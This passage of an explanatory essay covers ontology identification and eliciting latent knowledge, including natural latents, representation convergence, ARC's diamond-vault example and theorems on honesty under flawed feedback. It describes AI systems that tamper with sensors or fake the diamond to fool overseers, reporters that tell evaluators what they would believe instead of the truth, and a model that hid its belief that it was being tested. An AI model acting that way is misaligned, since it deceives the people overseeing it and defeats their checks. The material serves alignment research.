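Real cases usually satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the theorem includes error bounds. Wentworth and Lorell measure the mediation error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as de Blanc did for his maps. The redundancy error is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the latent variable after you see one of the two parts. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. With two observables, the uncertainty in the translation is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

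In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent once you know the bias. The more frequent side is nearly redundant, because it is usually the same in both batches.

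After seeing the second batch, Carol would have 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average about the winner of the first. Most of this comes from coins whose chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half, which make up about 6% of cases. The theorem then implies that someone who knows only the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the winner. A direct calculation gives roughly 0.04 bits, so the bound is correct but loose.

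The winning side is not a natural latent, because the two batches also share information about how strongly the coin favours that side. The example illustrates only the step from redundancy to translation.

### What the theorem does for an ontological crisis

The theorem applies to a single agent if we treat Alice as its old model and Bob as its new one. If the agent's goal depends on a natural latent, the new model's variables determine the latent's value, so the agent can keep pursuing the goal. De Blanc's search for φ returns some map even if no good one exists, whereas the theorem identifies, before anyone knows the new model, concepts that are safe to build a goal on. This suggests that the programmer of the temperature agent should have defined the goal by what separate parts of the room have in common, rather than by the motion of atoms.

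The guarantee requires both models to make the same predictions about the observables, so it covers only what the old model predicted correctly. Armstrong's agent maximises pleasure over time and then discovers relativity. The old and new physics give almost identical predictions for clocks at everyday speeds, so the concept of time should carry over there. Their predictions differ near the speed of light, and the agent might send people travelling that fast. An agent that pursues its goal hard may well end up in situations that its old model never described properly. Its actions can also break the conditions for the guarantee. If it warms one thermometer with a flame, the thermometers in the room no longer agree, and a single reading no longer reveals the room's temperature.

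Natural latents also don't always exist. One exists only if some quantity that you can calculate from either observable alone accounts for all the correlation between the two. The heights of a parent and child are correlated, for instance, but no quantity you can calculate from either height alone explains the correlation. Where natural latents do exist, they depend on which observables you choose. Two chemical tests would class carbon-14 with ordinary carbon, while two precise weighings would separate them.

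Even when a translation exists, the theorem doesn't locate the concept in a real network. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Checking a proposed translation is also difficult. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's answer, translated into human terms, with the answer a person reaches by reasoning from a translation of the model's inputs. The two should match, but they may match on all the training examples and differ on new ones. For images of just ten by ten black or white pixels, a complete check would cover 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. The paper proposes checking a much smaller set of concepts that contains everything relevant to the task, but someone has to find those concepts first.

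The largest gap concerns values. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a post by someone studying the theory, criticizes the theory's standard examples for being things such as gases, dogs and biased coins, and very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. One commenter doubted that even "chair" would qualify, because what chairs have in common is that a person can sit on them. Wentworth's own example of the smile raises the same difficulty. People care whether a smiling friend is really happy, and that matters most when the outward signs don't reveal it. If the observables are things other people can see, happiness in such a case fails the redundancy condition.

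### More detail or a different theory

How much the theorem helps also depends on how the model changes. In the simplest case Pärnpuu describes, the new model only adds detail, and a "bridge law" connects each old term to a new one, as in the molecular theory of heat. The theorem gives a reason to expect such a connection whenever the old term is a natural latent.

Bridge laws fail when one old category corresponds to many different things in the new model, a situation philosophers call multiple realizability. Pain is the usual example, since different physical states may underlie it in humans and chimpanzees, or in one person at different times. The theorem still holds in such cases, because a function can send many detailed states to the same value. But someone has to determine which brain states count as pain, and Pärnpuu warns that outward behaviour can mislead.

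Pärnpuu considers incommensurability the hardest case. The term comes from the philosophy of science, and Pärnpuu uses Paul Feyerabend's account of it. Newton's and Einstein's theories both predict planetary motion well, but Feyerabend held that their concepts have no logical relation and that only the shared observations connect them. Pärnpuu concludes that neither logic nor more data would be enough, and that an agent would need to understand the theories themselves.

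The theorem partly answers Feyerabend, because it starts from shared predictions. If both theories correctly predict two parts of the world, and the new theory explains everything that connects those parts, then any natural latent in the old theory is a function of the new theory's variables, however unfamiliar those are. Feyerabend may still be right about concepts that aren't natural latents.

### Do trained systems share concepts?

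Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that AI systems already share many concepts with people and with each other. Part of it comes from Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" in 2024. The hypothesis is that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some networks learn from text and others from images.

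Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each pair, they listed the picture's ten nearest neighbours inside a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours inside a language model, then counted how many the two lists had in common. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

Later tests have narrowed the claim considerably. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. They corrected for this in 204 pairs of vision and language models by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions, recalculating the scores, and using the results as a baseline. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models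 fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure that compares representations as a whole, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. As language models became more capable, their representations matched those of vision models more closely in which items were near each other, but not in how far apart items were.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers connected all 1,024 items by the shortest possible network of links, then counted the links that two models shared. All 204 pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, and the agreement generally grew with capability. The researchers then gave a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. When a 10% difference cut a link's weight by about three-fifths, the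 score fell to 35% of its original value. When a 1% difference had the same effect, it fell to less than 6%. The improvement with capability also flattened, which is more informative than the lower scores because a stricter test was bound to lower them.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence against convergence. They suspected that two models can agree on an item's neighbours only because a set of 1,024 pictures contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the average overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models or pairs of language models scored 0.35 to 0.62 in similarly enlarged sets. Given a picture of a car, a vision model may find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds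 a caption about the same make of car.

Koepke and colleagues also tried 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured capability with reasoning and knowledge tests, the newer models no longer followed the earlier upward trend. More detailed captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models agreed on broad categories, even in the larger sets.

This suggests that a coarse concept in a goal, such as "dog", has a good chance of having a counterpart in another system's model, while finer distinctions are much less likely to have one. Many hard cases, such as how much a chimpanzee resembles a person, depend on fine distinctions. The experiments also compare finished models and don't test whether a goal survives a change of model.

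Models trained on human pictures and text might also share concepts because people made the data. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, by comparison, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could still be read from its network.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts that were new to human chess. They taught these concepts to four grandmasters, using positions that illustrated each one, and all four became better at solving such positions. In the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that humans lack but can learn.

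This is good evidence that a concept can pass between very different minds. But chess is an unusually favorable case, because the grandmasters and AlphaZero already agreed on the board, the pieces and the rules. The researchers also kept only concepts that another AI system could learn, so the experiment doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge could not have been taught.

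## Whether an AI can be trained to report in human terms

Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters took a team of researchers and a game with fixed rules. It would be simpler to ask an AI what it knows and have it answer in ordinary language. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI to report what it knows about things that people can't check for themselves. Their report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment. As in Wentworth's pointers problem, the gap is between a person's concepts and an AI's, not between an agent's old and new models. Christiano and colleagues use MIRI's term "ontology identification" for bridging this gap.

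### The diamond in the vault

In the report's main example, an AI protects a diamond by running a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video looks best. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. If one of them swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, the video looks just as good.

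More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to depend on them, because a clever enough plan could fool those too. They argued that the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards. They therefore proposed adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and have to hope that it stays honest in the others.

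Suppose that the person and the predictor both reason with networks of variables linked by probabilities, but use different variables. The predictor tracks what occupies each point in space. The person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" and "out of the country". Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator reads the predictor's internal state z, finds the point that holds the diamond, and converts it into the person's category. Its answer is f(z).
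- The human simulator takes only the actions a and the predicted video v, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and says that. Its answer is h(a, v).

People judge the training cases correctly, so f(z) = h(a, v) on every one and both reporters get a perfect score. The reporters give different answers only when something fools people, which is when the developers need the reporter most. If the trainers mislabel a case, the human simulator scores higher than the other reporter because it makes the same mistake.

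### Why better data doesn't separate them

Christiano and colleagues test training methods through a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" looks for any situation, however unlikely, in which it fails.

The builder might have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find. If the operator exploits flaw 9 and an observer considers only flaws 12, 17 and 90, the observer notices nothing, and a reporter that imitates the observer gets the case wrong. But the breaker can describe a reporter that still reasons with human concepts and checks all 100 flaws. This reporter passes the training but misses any attack that relies on physics no human knows.

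AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. The breaker replies that training a network to predict something may take far less computation than finding an explanation that people can follow. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. If so, with the same amount of computation, the vault's AI would still rely on physics that its overseers don't understand.

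As a last resort, people could adopt whichever model predicts the videos best, even if they don't understand where it came from. This could create an ontology mismatch, because the best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the videos but could no longer tell whether the diamond was in the room. They would be in the position of de Blanc's agent. Christiano and colleagues thought that people might recognise the right correspondence between the new model and their own concepts once they saw it, but wanted a procedure that would work for any model.

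They doubted that the mismatch would resemble the usual example, an AI that thinks in atoms or strings. They worried more about messy computations that people wouldn't recognise as abstractions. They couldn't say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

Even if both reporters fit the data, the training method could still favour the direct translator for some other reason. Christiano and colleagues tried five penalties and found a possible failure for each.

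| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The translator needs only definitions of human concepts, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | For a very large predictor, the definitions may be longer than the model of a human |
| Long computation | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Reading a predictor with 10¹³ variables may take longer than simulating a person |
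| Reliance on the predictor's last steps | The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out the theft, before it works out the video | A reporter may see early on that people will never notice a theft, and answer "no theft" before it knows whether one will occur |
| Working with many different predictors | The translator fits one predictor, while the simulator needs only a video | The simulator can memorise its own predictor and talk nonsense with any other |
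| Inconsistent answers | The simulator may report tampering in one case and deny it in a nearly identical one | A reporter can learn to tell false stories that agree with each other |

The report describes these failures as possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. In a later online discussion, a critic compared the problem to the "no free lunch" theorems, which rule out a learning method that works for every conceivable task but have hardly held back machine learning. A defender replied that there is plenty of evidence that learning works in practice, but no comparable evidence that an AI's concepts will translate into human terms by default.

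The report was optimistic. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### What a reporter would do for de Blanc's agent

A working reporter would do much of what de Blanc used φ for. An agent that had moved from atoms to quantum states could use its reporter to find the temperature each plan would produce, then apply its old utility function to the result. Unlike de Blanc's method, labelled examples could also distinguish two states with the same structure, as long as the labeller can tell them apart.

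But someone has to supply them. An agent on its own could use its old model's confident judgements, but the reporter might then learn to run the old model on the instrument readings instead of translating the new one. Such a reporter would be another form of the human simulator and would repeat the old model's mistakes. The agent might also need a new reporter each time its model changed.

A reporter also doesn't make an agent care about the answers. Christiano and colleagues planned for people to score predicted futures using the answers, and for developers to train an AI on those scores. They also limited the problem to questions with clear answers, so a solution wouldn't settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon or how much a chimpanzee matters.

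### Would a safe translator know too much?

One response to ARC's request for feedback argued that even this limited problem may be too demanding. It described a hypothetical automatic method for finding a reporter that meets two conditions. The reporter must never answer yes when the truth is no, although it may answer no when the truth is yes. It must also answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set that people labelled.

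Let T be the set of cases where the true answer is yes, and Bₖ the set where the reporters found so far say yes. By the safety guarantee, Bₖ lies inside T. Developers can therefore add the new yes cases to the training data and run the method again:

Bₖ₊₁ = Bₖ ∪ (new yes cases) ⊆ T

If they can always find a predictor that computes what the next reporter needs, the process continues until it covers every case. A few easy examples would then have produced a perfect oracle. The response acknowledges that it derives no formal contradiction and doesn't show that the process ever gets that far. This is a serious gap, since each round might add only one case.

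They found the oracle implausible because it would have to know people's values. If surgery turned a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules, its organs would look healthy, but it would starve because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond, however, would be as good as the original. To judge whether "healthy" and "diamond" still apply in such cases, a reporter must know what people want from dogs and diamonds, yet its training data contained only factual answers.

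A commenter replied that the reporter may leave ambiguous cases unresolved. A planner that looks for a clear yes can steer towards situations where the question has a clear answer, so nobody needs to label every arrangement of molecules. Another commenter noticed that the argument begins with cases where the question has a definite answer and ends with cases where it doesn't.

These replies defeat the argument as it stands. The dog is still a problem, because someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't realise that the case was doubtful, and the reporter would have to notice this for them. A fake diamond on the pedestal doesn't raise this problem.

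### What feedback can't guarantee

In June 2026 ARC's worry about the two reporters became a pair of theorems. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, began by separating truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it gives the value y that the agent itself considers most likely after observing o:

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every alternative y′

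Here P stands for the agent's own probabilities. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes the linesmen have taken bribes. Friedl and colleagues proved that honesty and truthfulness coincide for agents that are capable enough and have enough information. Rewarding correct answers would therefore encourage honesty if evaluators could always tell which answers were correct.

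The first theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose code reviewers always approve programs with a certain subtle bug, and the agent scores 1 for agreeing with them and 0 otherwise. The honest answer then scores 0 on those programs. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it behaves optimally in every situation under consideration. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the agent can't predict them.

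The second theorem assumes that evaluators give perfect feedback in training but would make mistakes elsewhere. In training, a goal that rewards the true answer therefore rewards exactly the same behaviour as one that rewards whatever the evaluator would say. If the training method does not favour some capable agents over others, it may produce an agent with the second goal, which will mislead people wherever the evaluator is wrong. The theorem shows that this can happen but gives no estimate of how often.

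The theorem adds to ARC's argument a precise statement of which methods can't guarantee honesty, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't rule out ARC's penalties, because they are meant to make training favour one capable agent over another. It also doesn't rule out methods that inspect the agent's internal workings.

The paper also assumes that the developers and the agent use the same set of variables and that every question refers to one of them, so it sets ontology mismatch aside. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model of the world. Their result is discouraging partly because it holds even without this problem.

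### Using what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, drop the assumption of shared concepts and find a use for the human simulator's ability to predict what people will believe. In an early experiment by other researchers, a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching on video sometimes praised it for merely being in front of the ball. Developers who knew that the evaluators believed the hand was grasping the ball could count the praise as praise for grasping.

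In the formal version, a person describes a course of events ξ by a list of feature strengths λ(ξ), and R gives the value of each feature. The true value of the events is λ(ξ)·R. But the person sees only an observation o, forms a belief ε(o) about the feature strengths, and gives the score ε(o)·R. Developers who know ε can often infer R from the scores.

Lang and Forré give an example with four features of computer code: vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. One program has the strengths (1, 0, 0, 1), but the reviewer misses the vulnerability and believes (0, 0, 0, 1). If the reviewer never notices a vulnerability in any program, the reviewer's scores contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and the inferred goal might reward them. Adding one program with a vulnerability that the reviewer notices is enough to fix this.

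Nobody has a list of the features that people actually use, so Lang and Forré propose to use an AI's features instead, written λ̂ and ε̂. This requires a single linear map Ψ that satisfies two conditions:

Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) and Ψε̂(o) = ε(o)

The first condition translates what happened, and the second translates what the person believes happened. "Linear" means that each human feature is a weighted sum of the AI's features. For example, "scary" might be 0.7 of one feature plus 0.3 of another. If the person values scariness at 1, those two features get the values 0.7 and 0.3. This is de Blanc's U∘φ in linear form. The linear form has a large advantage because developers can recover the person's goal without finding Ψ, as long as Ψ exists and the feedback is varied enough to determine the values of all the AI's features that matter.

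Whether a linear translation exists is an empirical question that the theory leaves open. A natural latent would have some translation into the AI's terms, but not necessarily a linear one. Lang and Forré are encouraged by sparse autoencoders, which use linear maps to turn a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Even with a linear translation, developers would need to model the evaluator's beliefs in the AI's terms.

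### Reading language models

Experiments so far have mostly tried to recover knowledge that a language model has but doesn't express. For testing such methods, Friedl and colleagues point to the "quirky" language models that Alex Mallen and colleagues built with hidden knowledge. They also cite "activation oracles" (2025), language models that learn to explain activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs.

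Anthropic's researchers later trained translators without labelled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) made two copies of a language model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. De Blanc's φ and φ⁻¹ are similar, but they translate into and out of an old model instead of English.

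The method shares a weakness with his. A good round trip proves that the description carries information, but the two copies could give words private meanings. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being understandable to people or faithful to the model. Still, the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models the team tested. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they helped auditors find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team checked its case studies with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and those with the tool did better than those without it.

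The other examples include a user's gender and occupation. All of these examples are real cases of latent knowledge, but people already have words for them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that uses a linear map at each layer of a network to read out the concepts in use there. The same limit applies to its results, which are words or pieces of words. None of this work tests whether a system can explain a concept that humans lack. The chess study came closer, but AlphaZero didn't have to put anything into words.

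Demand for such tools is growing because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to doing work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The company already uses monitors based on tools that turn internal activity into text, but as of December 2026, the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

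### ARC's current approach

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has taken a more ambitious route. It still refers readers to the 2021 report for its broader agenda, but it now works on formal explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director sets out a plan to explain why a model does well in training, use the explanation to predict what the model will do in new situations, and use those predictions to design a better training objective. The two reporters give the same answers in training for different reasons, and a good explanation would show which kind of reporter a given model is.

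The work is still at an early stage. The Alignment Research Center is currently running a public contest to improve its methods for estimating the behaviour of small networks with random weights. The aim is to get the estimates by analysing the network instead of running it on many samples.

The plan relies on two assumptions. One is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which ARC's director considers very likely. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was, which the director considers less than 50% likely. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.
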